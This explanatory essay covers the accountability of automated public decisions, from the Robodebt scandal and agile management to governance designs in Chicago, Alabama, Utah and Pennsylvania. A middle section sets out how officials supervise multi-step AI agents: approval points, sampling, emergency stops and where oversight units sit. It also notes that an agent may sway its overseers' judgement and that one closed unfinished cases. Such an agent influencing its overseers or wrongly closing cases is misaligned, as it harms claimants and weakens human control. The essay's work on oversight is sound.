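Robodebt, the Australian scheme whose targets discouraged staff from checking debt notices, ran from 2015 to 2019. Staff and lawyers had doubts about it even before it began. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, wanted to find people who had under-reported their earnings. Its compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the inquiry's overview, which the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces. The new scheme automated much of that work. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it raised a debt:

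1. The department took a person's income for the whole year from tax office records.
2. It divided that income equally among the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they could not, it demanded repayment of the benefit that the supposed extra income would have cost them.

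Suppose a student earned 13,000 dollars in ten fortnights of full-time work, then claimed benefits for the other sixteen and truthfully reported no earnings. Averaging spread her earnings across the year at 500 dollars a fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar above 100, she appeared to owe 200 dollars for each of the sixteen fortnights, or 3,200 dollars. As in the rent benefit, the error came from counting income in a period when the person did not earn it. But the rent benefit officer had an employer's letter, whereas the student might have to find payslips from as far back as 2010–11.

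The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme was flawed from the start. Many recipients' earnings varied widely from one fortnight to the next, so the results were often inaccurate, and the method did not calculate income as the Social Security Act required.

*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that in 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing. In early 2016, the compliance officer Colleen Taylor took her concerns to her supervisor and the help desk. Other public servants told the Royal Commission anonymously that they had felt silenced, and some left the public service.

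Lawyers, too, had raised concerns, advising the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The budget proposal that went to cabinet ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

The supervisors and help desks that heard the staff's warnings could correct a case or explain a procedure, but they could not decide whether the department should average incomes. The culture higher up also discouraged anyone from passing a warning on. According to SBS, an Australian broadcaster, a later inquiry into officials' conduct found that employees felt unable to raise risks because senior leaders were intimidating, and that colleagues often saw criticism as delaying the government's policy. The Australian Public Service Commission noted that when people did raise concerns and receive assurances, too few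 checked whether the assurances were kept.

The department paused the online system in January 2017 after public criticism. During the pause it worked on recipients' experience but kept the averaging. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found that the system complied with legislation and policy, and the system later resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since concluded that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

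The two departments were slow to share legal advice even with each other. According to Lawyers Weekly, the Royal Commission found that the Department of Social Services had not disclosed outside legal advice from August 2018 that should have prompted the Department of Human Services to consult the Solicitor-General sooner. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that the government had no proper legal basis for claiming debts solely from averaged income. The Department of Human Services then took six weeks to tell the Department of Social Services.

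The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019, and later cancelled the debts and repaid what it had collected. According to The New Daily (2024), the scheme had by then recovered more than 750 million dollars from almost 400,000 people, and reports had linked it to several suicides. In 2020 the government agreed to pay 1.8 billion dollars in repayments and compensation to settle a class action.

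The public service commissioner found that Kathryn Campbell, former head of the Department of Human Services, committed 12 breaches, including failures to seek legal advice and to respond sufficiently to criticism and whistleblowers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared her of corrupt conduct in 2026. It found that two other officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It referred neither for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

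Robodebt's revision loop had no owner who had to answer the objection to averaging. The department received many objections and kept changing the scheme. *Part A* of the Australian Public Service Commission's report on officials' conduct lists a manual programme and three renamed successors. But nobody had to state in writing, by a fixed date, whether dividing a yearly income by 26 gave a lawful figure for one fortnight, so the revisions dealt with other things.

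An owner alone would probably not have been enough, since some officials were willing to mislead the people who asked. The Ombudsman would also have needed access to the list of objections, to compare the department's account with what its compliance officers were reporting. The Royal Commission recommended creating a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and publishing business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also proposed that officials finalise any draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some of them only in principle.

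### Revision inside a hierarchy

Objections can also get lost even when nobody hides anything, because the people who run a service and the people who write its software often answer to different managers. *When line meets agile in public service organizations* is based on interviews with nearly 20 managers and specialists in the IT department of a state-owned Nordic postal company. From 2019 the department moved software development into more than 50 self-organising teams and kept its ordinary hierarchy for the older systems. Line managers were still responsible for budgets, recruitment and staff development, but no longer directed their employees' daily work. The agile teams were accountable for measures such as speed, error rates and completed tasks.

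The two sets of goals neither conflicted nor overlapped. One team member complained of "lots of confusion regarding who has the ownership of the resources". Some line managers responded by taking on a role nobody had assigned them. They attended the teams' meetings, asked about costs and morale, and settled differences informally with the agile coaches. The researchers attribute this to felt accountability, a person's expectation that an audience will judge their conduct and may reward or punish them for it.

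These were IT staff in a postal company, so the study can't show how caseworkers would behave, but its account of the gap probably carries over. In the rent benefit agency, programmers could meet every target for finished tasks and the claims office could meet its targets for decision times without the back pay error appearing in either set of figures. Relying on a conscientious manager to notice is risky, because felt accountability depends on which audience the manager has in mind. Robodebt's officials may well have felt accountable too, but to the ministers who wanted the savings. The agency could instead give both managers a shared target, such as the number of upheld objections still without a repair after 30 days.

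*Improvising Accountability* (Gagua, 2025) describes how staff at a Dutch regulator developed AI systems to choose which businesses to inspect before a formal accountability structure existed. Gagua spent a year and a half inside the agency, sat in on meetings and interviewed 15 people, including data scientists, inspectors and managers. A manager told her that his side thought the legal staff were handling the risk documentation, while the legal staff thought his side was. Gagua calls this "responsibility without mandate". Staff filled the gaps by drafting their own guidelines, deciding case by case what to disclose, and adapting a tool for explaining the model after they found that most users did not understand it.

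Gagua interprets the improvising as resilience and practical wisdom, and doubts that formal rules are always the answer. Her preliminary findings, from one agency, suggest that staff will look for ways to account for a system before anyone tells them to, which is a good reason to consult them before writing the procedure. But a business that wants to contest an inspection cannot rely on an arrangement that exists only in the habits of a few employees and may disappear when they change jobs.

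Formal structures can also be ineffective. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 empirical studies and found that audits supported accountability where regulation and staff capacity were strong, but became a formality in fragmented organisations. Impact assessments often began well but lost their effect as staff put documentation ahead of action. The effect of consultation depended partly on whether the organisation built people's input into its procedures or treated it as advice. An organisation that lists workers' objections without setting deadlines would be treating them as advice.

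Mergel's 2026 report describes what managers have to change. In the traditional style it describes, a supervisor sets detailed specifications and treats deviations as errors. An agile leader sets rough guidelines within which employees make decisions, reviews progress regularly and changes the plan in response to their feedback. The leader also asks team members what they need from their manager, and represents their work to senior management. In the rent benefit office, a claims manager working this way would take the back pay problem to the legal policy unit herself and keep asking until she got a reply.

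Mergel also wants managers to provide psychological safety, meaning that people can speak up without fear for their status or career. She lists statements that a manager can put to the team, for example that members look for systemic causes together when something goes wrong. Another is that the team never holds a mistake against anyone, which a public agency can promise only for honest mistakes. Mergel draws on the management scholar Amy Edmondson's distinction between failures that deserve blame, such as those caused by inattention, and failures that come from testing an idea under uncertainty. Her advice to review how the organisation assesses individuals is just as important, because an officer whose appraisal counts only closed files is worse off after spending an hour documenting a software fault.

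She reserves agile methods for complex, time-limited problems that need people from several departments, and keeps ordinary routines for everyday tasks. Her description covers repairing the definition of earnings but not paying rent benefits every month. Her evidence comes largely from general management research and interviews with leaders, so little of it concerns caseworkers.

Research on German administrations supports moderate expectations of agile working. Neumann, Kirklies and Hadorn (2024), in *Does agile improve value creation in government?*, interviewed 23 civil servants about 19 agile initiatives. Individual employees reported benefits such as greater well-being and new skills even where the changes were limited. Organisations saw gains, including in efficiency and cooperation between departments, only where they had adopted agile working extensively. The interviewees were early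 adopters describing their own projects, and the study did not measure effects on citizens.

### When the rules keep changing

Frequent rule changes add another source of unequal treatment, because a result can depend on the date as well as the officer. If the agency changes the rule in September, the program proposes ending the benefit of a woman who received back pay in March, but not that of a woman who receives the same amount in October. If the first woman appeals in November, the appeal board may not know which rule the program applied to her. Citizens also cannot plan around a rule that changes every few weeks, as they could around a strict but stable one.

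How serious this is depends on the kind of change. If the old version misread the law, the first woman was always entitled to her benefit. The error caused the inequality, and delaying the correction would only deny more people benefits they are owed. A policy change can create inequality even when neither version was wrong. If the agency lowers the score at which it opens a fraud inquiry from 80 to 70, for example, a person with a score of 75 faces an inquiry in October that she would have avoided in March. Agencies can therefore correct legal errors at once, but save other changes for one or two dates a year and announce them in advance.

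To keep decisions contestable, the agency needs version control, which programmers use to track every change to a program. Each version of a rule gets a number, start and end dates, a plain-language description, the reason for the change and the name of the official who approved it. The record of each decision includes the version number, the data as the program read them at the time, and any override with its reason. The appeal board can then look up the rule that applied and check the calculation. The Royal Commission recommended open business rules, but these would be of limited use to someone contesting an old debt if the agency published only the current ones.

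For a system that learns from data, the agency also has to keep the trained model, its thresholds and the code that prepares the data, because no one can reproduce a learned score from its description. It has to save the inputs too. After Allegheny County's faulty database queries, for example, only a record of what the models had received could show which families had a wrong score.

Dated records also make it practical to reopen earlier cases after a legal error, which the agency should do without waiting for appeals. If the analyst extends the search to the past three years and finds 240 benefits that ended after a single high month, checking them at half an hour each would take 120 hours. The agency should start from its own records, ask claimants only for what is missing, and give them the benefit of the doubt where old documents are gone. Under Robodebt, by contrast, recipients had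 to disprove the department's inference.

Some reopened files will show that the agency paid too much. Whether it may or must reclaim the money depends on national law. Where officials have a choice, they should hesitate to make claimants repay money they received because of an error in the agency's own software, particularly if the claimants reported everything correctly. If reopening cases regularly led to new debts, claimants would also have good reason not to tell officers about faults they noticed.

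## Supervising AI agents that act in many steps

The rent benefit software gives the officer one result at a time, a proposal that he can accept or change. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a chain of actions without a person approving each one. Most current agents combine a large language model with access to other software, such as a case file or an email account. Suppose the agency gives an agent the goal of completing a review whenever a claimant's earnings rise. For each case it takes twelve actions:

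1. It opens the payroll record.
2. It compares the total with the limit.
3. It selects a type of review.
4. It searches the document archive.
5. It summarises the documents.
6. It drafts a letter to the claimant.
7. It sends the letter.
8. It reads the reply.
9. It enters a figure for regular earnings.
10. It recalculates the benefit.
11. It marks the review as complete.
12. It instructs the payment system to continue, change or stop the benefit.

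In the woman's case, the agent searches the archive for payslips and misses her employer's letter. It then writes to ask whether her income rose in May. She truthfully answers yes, the agent enters 2,100 euros as her regular earnings, and the payments stop. An officer will struggle to find a single wrong decision, because the search was too narrow, the question was badly worded, and the new figure followed from her answer. Overriding the last action would save her June rent, but her file would still contain the wrong earnings and a reply that seems to confirm them.

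Rystrøm and colleagues put agents in the last of their five classes of government AI, and describe a shift from judging single outputs to supervising a running process. Someone must be able to watch the work, interrupt it, and answer for the whole course of action. They therefore warn against applying findings about chatbots to agents that move between systems, since a person can read every answer a chatbot gives. The same caution applies to the evidence on overrides from Allegheny, Colorado and Dane County, because the tools there produced only a score or a recommendation.

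Research on agents in public agencies has barely begun. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 frequently cited papers on AI in public administration from 2019 to 2025 and found none that studied agents. Their selection favours older papers, which have had more time to collect citations, and agents based on language models began to appear only in 2023. The review may have missed some studies, but an agency that introduces an agent today has little evidence from similar organisations to draw on.

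### What governments are doing with agents

The World Economic Forum (2026) describes a hypothetical applicant who claims housing benefit at nine on a Sunday evening. By Monday morning, three agencies have assessed the claim and it has been approved, without any employee taking part.

Actual projects are much narrower. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions sought a supplier for a system that works out why people are calling about benefits and sends them to the right member of staff. The contract is worth up to £23.4 million, according to TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims*. The UK government also plans to use agents in national services, starting with an optional assistant for jobseekers that it is developing with the AI company Anthropic. A pilot was expected to start later in 2026, according to *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public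 services*, a January 2026 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Estonia is upgrading its government chatbot, Bürokratt, so that it can look up information across public databases.

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from several countries recommended using agents only for defined, low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, with human approval at checkpoints, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Six international cybersecurity agencies published guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI*. Work that involves reading earnings records and being able to stop a rent payment would probably not count as low-risk or non-sensitive.

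Staff shortages push agencies towards less human oversight. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that budget cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop to check or approve the system's work. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wants agents to do the work and report back, with minimal permissions and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping people involved. Rojas works in IT and security, where mistakes have different consequences from those in a benefits office, but a claims manager with three officers faces a similar shortage.

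### How German agencies oversee software

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, asked whether public agencies' existing oversight could cope with AI agents. They reviewed the literature and held six semi-structured interviews with officials from six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal).

Oversight was well established only where the law required it, as with data protection. Separate units handled it, and many could veto a project. Project teams consulted these units at specific points, such as the start of a project or the use of a new kind of data, and oversight largely ended once a unit approved. Interviewees often described the relationship as adversarial, and some had cut back their plans before showing them to compliance staff. Outside the digital units, employees had heavy workloads and few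 digital skills, so they saw supervising an imperfect tool as one more burden. Projects ran more smoothly where specialists from several departments sat on the same steering team.

This arrangement suits software that rarely changes. An agent acts all day, and a compliance unit that approved the rent benefit agent in March would not see the badly worded letter it sends in May. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend moving much of the oversight to the departments whose work the agents do, supported by central coordination and specialists for testing and audits. They also want agencies to design the monitoring screens with the staff who will use them. A benefit officer needs to see "searched for payslips, found none", which a technical log may record only as a string of commands.

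The recommendation gives more work to the employees whom the interviewees described as overloaded. Schmitz and colleagues also recognise that an agent may influence the judgement of the workers overseeing it, which is one reason they would keep some central oversight. They inferred their conclusions about agents from how the agencies managed other digital projects. The sample was small and limited to Germany, and all six officials had attended a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so they probably knew more about it than most of their colleagues.

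### Choosing which actions need approval

Suppose the rent benefit agent handles 60 cases a day and takes 12 actions in each. Checking all 720 actions for a minute each would take 12 hours a day, the work of one and a half officers. But two of the actions in each case, sending the claimant a letter and stopping her payment, are hard to undo. The agency can't take back an alarming letter once she has read it, and she can lose her flat if her payment stops. Approving only these two actions would take officers two hours a day.

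| What the agent does | Actions a day | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reads, compares, searches, summarises, drafts and calculates | 480 | The system logs each action, and officers check a sample |
| Enters the earnings figure and marks the review as complete | 120 | The system logs both, and any officer can restore the earlier entry |
| Sends a letter | 60 | An officer approves it first |
| Continues, changes or stops a payment | 60 | An officer approves it first |
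| Opens a fraud inquiry or changes its own permissions | 0 | The agent has no access to these functions |

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a person should confirm any action that sends, publishes, approves, spends or updates a record, unless the action is demonstrably low-impact and trivial to reverse. The earnings entry probably doesn't qualify for that exception, because the benefit amount depends on it. A separate approval would add a third hour. The agency could instead treat the new figure as provisional until an officer approves the payment, so that one check covers both. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, similarly recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether an organisation's human oversight still works.

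The two-hour estimate assumes that each check takes one minute, which is long enough to read a short letter but not to find out what somebody regularly earns. If 6 of the 60 cases end with a proposal to stop the benefit and an officer spends half an hour on each, those six take three hours. The other 114 approvals take almost two, so the total is nearly five hours. This is still much less than twelve, and the officers spend most of it on the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. The Canadian guide tells departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need and who will provide it, and to allow for reviewers getting tired.

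Officers also have to check some of the actions that need no approval, because small errors accumulate. If each of the twelve actions in a case is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, about 89 per cent of cases (0.99^12) would be free of errors. About seven of the 60 cases each day would contain at least one error. Officers should sample whole cases rather than single actions, since no step in the woman's review looks very wrong by itself. Reading five cases a day would take an hour at a minute per action.

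Whether an action can be undone also depends on the systems around the agent. The Canadian guide gives the example of an agent that drafts replies to the public and passes their requests to the right team. In the ticketing system, some replies automatically mark a request as resolved, so the agent closes cases that nobody has finished. The guide suggests removing the agent's ability to change a request's status, pausing the agent automatically if it tries, and giving employees a tested way to reopen cases. For the rent benefit, the agency would have to check whether marking a review as complete also starts the period for objections. If it does, restoring the earlier entry may not give the claimant back her time to object, and the action should move to the group of actions that need approval.

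The claims office is best placed to hold the power to suspend the agent, because its officers see the letters and the replies. The IT security team also needs to be able to cut off the agent's access, but it would not recognise a misleading question about earnings. Canada's guide calls for a named owner with a deputy, an external way to stop the agent, and a pause whenever it is unclear who the owner is. Australia allows a looser model, which the Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* calls "human-on-the-loop", where systems run by themselves while people observe and intervene when necessary. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) says that authorised staff can monitor such systems in real time and pause or stop them. An officer watching 720 actions a day in real time will see most of them only as lines going past, unless the system alerts him to the unusual ones.

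Stopping an agent can leave cases half finished. If claimants have ten working days to reply, about 600 cases are open at any time. Pausing the agent prevents new letters, but the deadlines in letters already sent keep running. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that an emergency stop works only if somebody has anticipated the events that should trigger it, and that a rollback needs a safe state to return to. A benefits office can define such a state in advance. The agency continues payments, as in any other pause, suspends the deadlines, and gives officers a list of open cases showing the last action in each.

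European agencies can't count on the AI Act to settle these arrangements. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that its oversight rules assume people can follow a system's behaviour as it happens and stop or reverse it, which is difficult with agents. The Act also does not clearly require agencies to implement every oversight measure the provider specifies. Agencies that want approval points therefore have to write them into their own procedures.

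### Whether a reviewer at the end comes too late

Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, thinks governments rely too much on the person who checks the final result, a mistake he calls the "oversight fallacy" (*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, 2026). By the time a reviewer sees an outcome, other people have already chosen the system's objectives, its data and the trade-offs between competing aims. The woman's case fits this description. When the payment instruction reaches the officer, the file contains the payroll total and her own confirmation, with no sign that an employer's letter exists.

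Santoro proposes that officials set limits before a system starts work on what it may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act without a person, and which results trigger a review or a shutdown. To win a contract, suppliers would have to show how their systems apply these limits.

Santoro's argument rests mainly on an imaginary city whose management system gradually directs investment to neighbourhoods that are already doing well. One of his real examples, Allegheny County's screening tool, counts against this argument, because call workers who could open the original records caught many scores that were too low. A late review is much weaker when the reviewer sees only what the agent has selected. The benefit officer therefore needs access to the archive and a list of what the agent searched for but did not find. Santoro would keep review, and expects it to work better once the limits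 are in place.

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments (2026)* suggests on theoretical grounds that people supervising an agent may approve a policy for a whole class of actions rather than each action. Santoro gives the task of setting limits to legislators, city leaders, agencies and procurement staff, and does not mention a role for caseworkers. Yet a caseworker who has read hundreds of replies would know that people who receive back pay will answer yes when asked whether their income rose.

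To use that knowledge, officers need to be there when the agency writes the agent's goal. "Complete each review within ten days" and "establish what the claimant regularly earns" lead to different searches and letters. Officers also need a test version of the agent that they can run on closed cases, including the woman's, so they can read every letter before a claimant does. If they find a problem, they should be able to add an approval point, for instance whenever earnings rise for a single month. Removing an approval point could require the head of claims to agree. The agency can set aside time for this work from the hours the agent saves.

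Officers can also lose the knowledge that makes their advice useful. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) describes employees moving from completing tasks to managing agents. The Canadian guide warns that people who hand over their core tasks may become slower to notice mistakes, and it recommends that experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand and compare the results. In the rent benefit office, each officer could complete a few reviews a month without the agent.

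### When claimants use AI as well

Citizens can also use AI to deal with the government, which gives officers more to check. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI and strains a service. The paper collects 84 possible cases from 11 jurisdictions, each attributed to AI by an official or another credible source. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

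In 87 per cent of the cases, language models made it easy to write legally sophisticated text, and people mostly submitted it themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Their method can't prove that AI caused the increases, and some began before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* gives an early impression of what may follow. Its writer asked an agent whether the council tax on a house was fair compared with the neighbours'. The agent reported that the house was in a higher band and suggested next steps. The writer stopped it there, but estimated that an appeal would have taken one click and cost about 12 pence.

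Many such requests will be justified, and some will come from people whom complicated forms used to discourage, but all of them need an answer. If the rent benefit agent's cases rose by 55 per cent, from 60 to 93 a day, the two approvals per case would take just over three hours a day instead of two hours. If the agency still allowed only two hours, each approval would get 39 seconds. Longer submissions would make the problem worse. The agency should therefore decide beforehand whether to handle a higher volume with more officers or with a longer wait while payments continue, so that officers don't have to shorten their checks.

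Governments can reduce demand quickly with fees, limits on submissions or compulsory appointments, but these measures most deter poorer people and those with fewer digital skills. Many jurisdictions also prohibit fees for welfare applications. Governments can instead increase capacity. In a quarter of the 84 cases, they introduced their own AI tools, nearly always for a single step. If they replace those tools with agents that handle whole cases, each officer will have still more actions to oversee.

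Schmitz and colleagues recommend preparing before a surge by finding out which services are most exposed, adding digital identity checks and clarifying which responses are legal. They also expect structured forms to reduce the strain. For the rent benefit, a form with a separate field for one-off payments would let the woman enter her 900 euros of back pay, and an officer could check that figure with her employer without searching a long letter for it.

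## Four governance designs compared

The rent benefit agency is invented, but public bodies have tried parts of its arrangement. Chicago gave residents a say over policing and schools. Alabama and Utah let child welfare workers write an individual plan for each family and closely reviewed a sample of the results. Boston and Portland are improving the data that city staff can use, and Pennsylvania has agreed with a union on how state employees will work with generative AI. This section compares who decides in each design, who may depart from the rule or the system, who reviews the decision, who can change the rule, and what is known about the results. The first two designs predate today's AI, but each gave people at the local level real authority for years.

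### Chicago's beat meetings and school councils

In 1988 the Illinois legislature gave each public school in Chicago an elected council. Six parents, two local residents, two teachers and the principal sat on it, and high schools added a student. The council hired the principal on a four-year contract and approved the school's improvement plan and budget. Five years later the police department began a programme in which residents and officers met regularly to choose which problems to tackle first on their beat, the small area that one team of officers patrols. If they chose a house where people sold drugs, residents might note when visitors came, officers might watch the house, and city lawyers might put pressure on the landlord.

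Archon Fung studied both programmes as examples of accountable autonomy rather than simple decentralisation. The city trained residents and council members, and gave priority to requests from beat meetings when sending crews to mend street lights or tow abandoned cars. Schools had to write an annual plan, and beat officers kept written plans that their superiors could read. A second state law, in 1995, let the central school administration put a failing school on probation and remove its principal.

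The local groups seldom had to depart from a rule, because they wrote their own plans. They could choose their priorities and methods. A council could pay for reading teachers instead of computers, but it could not ignore state law, and a beat meeting could not order an arrest. A group could revise a plan that failed, but only the legislature and the city's leaders could change the division of powers, as the legislature did in 1995.

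Fung found that residents of poor neighbourhoods attended beat meetings at least as often as those of richer ones, apparently because they had more crime to worry about, although critics of local control often expect wealthier people to dominate it. Within a neighbourhood, however, homeowners and better-educated people were more likely to attend. Groups in troubled areas did better when a trained facilitator kept them to a method of choosing a problem, making a plan and checking what happened.

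The programmes' citywide effects are harder to determine. Crime fell in Chicago during the 1990s, but it also fell in most other large American cities. Some schools improved a great deal and others hardly at all. The school administration also began holding back pupils who failed tests, which makes the councils' effect difficult to isolate.

A benefits agency could borrow the meetings and the written plans to decide which software faults to repair first or how to word a letter about rising earnings, but it could not let each town decide what counts as earnings. Neighbourhoods may reasonably differ on whether burglary or noise matters more, but two claimants with the same back pay have the same legal claim wherever they live. Police beats were also small enough for officers and residents to get to know one another, which a national agency and its claimants cannot do.

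### Individual plans and deep reviews in Alabama and Utah

By the mid-2000s, child welfare agencies in at least thirty American states had conceded that they were breaking the law on a large scale, or courts had found that they were. The usual remedy was a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. In *Legal Accountability in the Service-Based Welfare State*, Noonan, Sabel and Simon (2008) explain why many decrees disappointed. An early one in Missouri tried to control workers with rules, even specifying how many hours of training foster parents needed. New Jersey's 2004 plan emphasised results but contained about 240 enforceable requirements. The state failed most of them in the first year, which left managers with no idea where to start.

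Utah's first agreement, in 1994, ordered a mental health assessment for every child, including babies, and the parties took a long time to change even that requirement. State funding and the number of caseworkers both grew by more than half, but there was almost no sign of progress on most of the agreed measures. In 1998 the parties returned to court and began again, with help from people who had worked on the reform in Alabama, where a lawsuit filed in 1988 had led to a different kind of decree.

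Under the Alabama and Utah model, a caseworker and a team decide together how to help a family. The team usually includes the parents, a health professional, a therapist and the child's lawyer, and the child joins from about age ten in Alabama and twelve in Utah. Local offices once had to choose services from a central list, but now control money to buy what a family needs. In one Utah case, a father could not find a parenting class that fitted his working hours, so the caseworker obtained the course materials and taught him herself. Courts still have to approve a child's removal from home.

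Utah calls its norms guidelines. A few, mostly about procedure and paperwork, are strict, but even these allow "documented exceptions" if the worker explains and substantiates the reason. This is very close to overriding a computer's result with a written reason, except that the worker departs from a rule made by people.

The main check on this freedom is the Quality Service Review, which assesses whether the plan suits the child, whereas an ordinary audit checks whether the file contains a current plan.

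1. The organisers draw a random sample, balanced by age, sex and type of case. In Utah they took 72 of about 1,500 cases in Salt Lake City each year and 24 in each of the four smaller regions.
2. Two reviewers, at least one of them experienced, spend about two days on each case. They read the file, then interview the child, the family, the carers and others who know the child, such as a teacher.
3. They score the case on 21 indicators from 1 to 6, where 4 is the minimum acceptable. Some indicators concern the child's condition over the past 30 days and the others the agency's work over the past 90. No case can pass if the child is unsafe, however good the other scores are.
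4. The reviewers compare scores with one another, settle disagreements and discuss the findings with the caseworker and supervisor, who can appeal.
5. They combine the scores for the region and meet its staff to discuss what explains the recurring failures.

The fourth step can completely change a judgement by revealing problems that checking forms for completeness could not. In one case, two reviewers had praised a team for working with a school to restrain an autistic teenager safely when he became upset. Another reviewer, who had experience with older autistic children, noticed that school staff had recently restrained him five times, although he was disruptive less often at home. The school may have been too quick to restrain him, or may not have noticed what upset him. The team had considered neither possibility, so the reviewers lowered its score.

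Reviews also led to changes in the rules. When Utah's analysts saw that children placed with relatives were doing worse than other foster children, administrators reviewed more of these cases. They concluded that staff had favored relatives too strongly and given them too little training and support. The state revised its guidelines, and its director of child services reported noticeably better results.

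Scores from Utah's Northern region, where reviewers examined 24 cases a year, show a large improvement in the agency's work:

| Share of sampled cases rated acceptable | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's work overall | 58% | 83% | 96% |
| Long-term view in the child's plan | 25% | 71% | 92% |
| Child's prospects of a permanent home | 42% | 71% | 88% |
| Child's condition overall | 100% | 96% | 100% |

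The rise in the first row, from 14 acceptable cases to 23, is very unlikely to be luck, though a four-point difference between two years is only one case. The last row could not have improved, because every sampled child's overall condition was already acceptable in 2003. The figures are therefore strong evidence that staff learned to work as the reviewers wanted, but weaker evidence that children were better off, except in their prospects of a permanent home.

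Noonan and colleagues claim only "impressionistic evidence" that the model improves performance. The scores do not account for case difficulty or track children over the long term. Noonan and both colleagues had also served as reviewers in Utah, so they knew the process well but were not detached from it.

Court supervision ended in Alabama in January 2007, and in May the parties in Utah agreed to end it in stages. Each of Alabama's 67 counties had at some point met the target of 85 per cent acceptable cases, but three of the ten counties in the latest review missed it. In Jefferson County, which has a fifth of the state's caseload, the agency's work was adequate in only 57 per cent of cases, and nearly a third of frontline posts had changed hands within a year.

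The Alabama judge accepted failures of this kind if the state had a good explanation, or had found the problem itself and started a plausible correction. An organisation that reports its faults can pass this test easily even if it corrects them slowly, but one that hides them will find it hard. Noonan and colleagues call the decision debatable, partly because the judge said so little about who would hold the agency to account afterwards. Utah's agreement went further by committing the state to keep the reviews until at least the end of 2010, publish the data, and let committees drawn from local organisations and businesses take part as reviewers.

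### Street data in Boston and Portland

Goldsmith and Yang name Boston, Portland and San José as cities testing digital systems to manage the kerb, which means deciding who may park, unload or stop on each stretch of street, and when. The cities are also testing connected sensors meant to make streets safer for pedestrians. Goldsmith told the Harvard Kennedy School that Boston had digitised and mapped its kerb rules, and that its chief innovation officer, Santi Garces, had made it easier for employees to reach data with AI tools. He said Portland officials treated the work mainly as a problem of managing change, running targeted pilots and using the data to revise regulations and build public support.

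An employee who can look up a street's rules in seconds can answer a shopkeeper's question about a loading bay immediately, but that does not give her the authority to move the bay. In the interview, Goldsmith describes better information in Boston and better-tested rules in Portland, but he names no decision that staff there used to refer to their superiors and now make themselves. His example of the traffic engineer and the walk signal does not come from either city. The city government also appears to keep the power to change rules, and can revise kerb regulations after a pilot.

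Goldsmith gave no measured results for either city. Goldsmith and Yang do cite an OECD finding that 67 per cent of its member countries use AI to improve public services, but that figure measures adoption, not whether decisions improve. A city could find out fairly cheaply. Suppose staff take 60 days on average to approve a change to a loading bay, and 20 days with the new tools. That would be a gain unless the city later had to reverse 30 of every 100 changes, up from 10. The city would also need to compare its results with those of similar districts that did not yet have the tools, as the King County trial compared two groups of inspectors.

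Portland's method suits kerbs because the city controls the rules and can undo a bad change by replacing a sign. A benefits agency has that freedom over its letters, its forms and the threshold at which software refers a case to an officer, but parliament sets the conditions for a benefit. A badly designed pilot could also harm claimants in ways that ending it would not repair. Boston's effort to give staff the relevant records when they make a decision transfers easily to a benefits agency, where the officer needed such access because the employer's letter was in another archive.

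Goldsmith worries that many governments treat AI as something to buy, when they also need to rethink workflows, management and labour relations. Pennsylvania began rethinking labour relations earlier than most.

### Pennsylvania's agreement with SEIU Local 668

In January 2024 Pennsylvania became the first American state to sign an agreement with OpenAI, for a pilot of ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of its chatbot. Steve Catanese leads SEIU Local 668, a union with about 10,000 members in state government, many of them in social services and benefits. He saw a threat to their jobs and asked the state for talks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026).

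The talks produced two documents in March 2025. Governor Josh Shapiro published a letter of commitments to state employees, and his Office of Administration signed a binding "side letter" with the union that supplements their existing contract. *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections*, a case study by the AI policy non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that the side letter formally sets up a Generative AI Labor and Management Collaboration Group.

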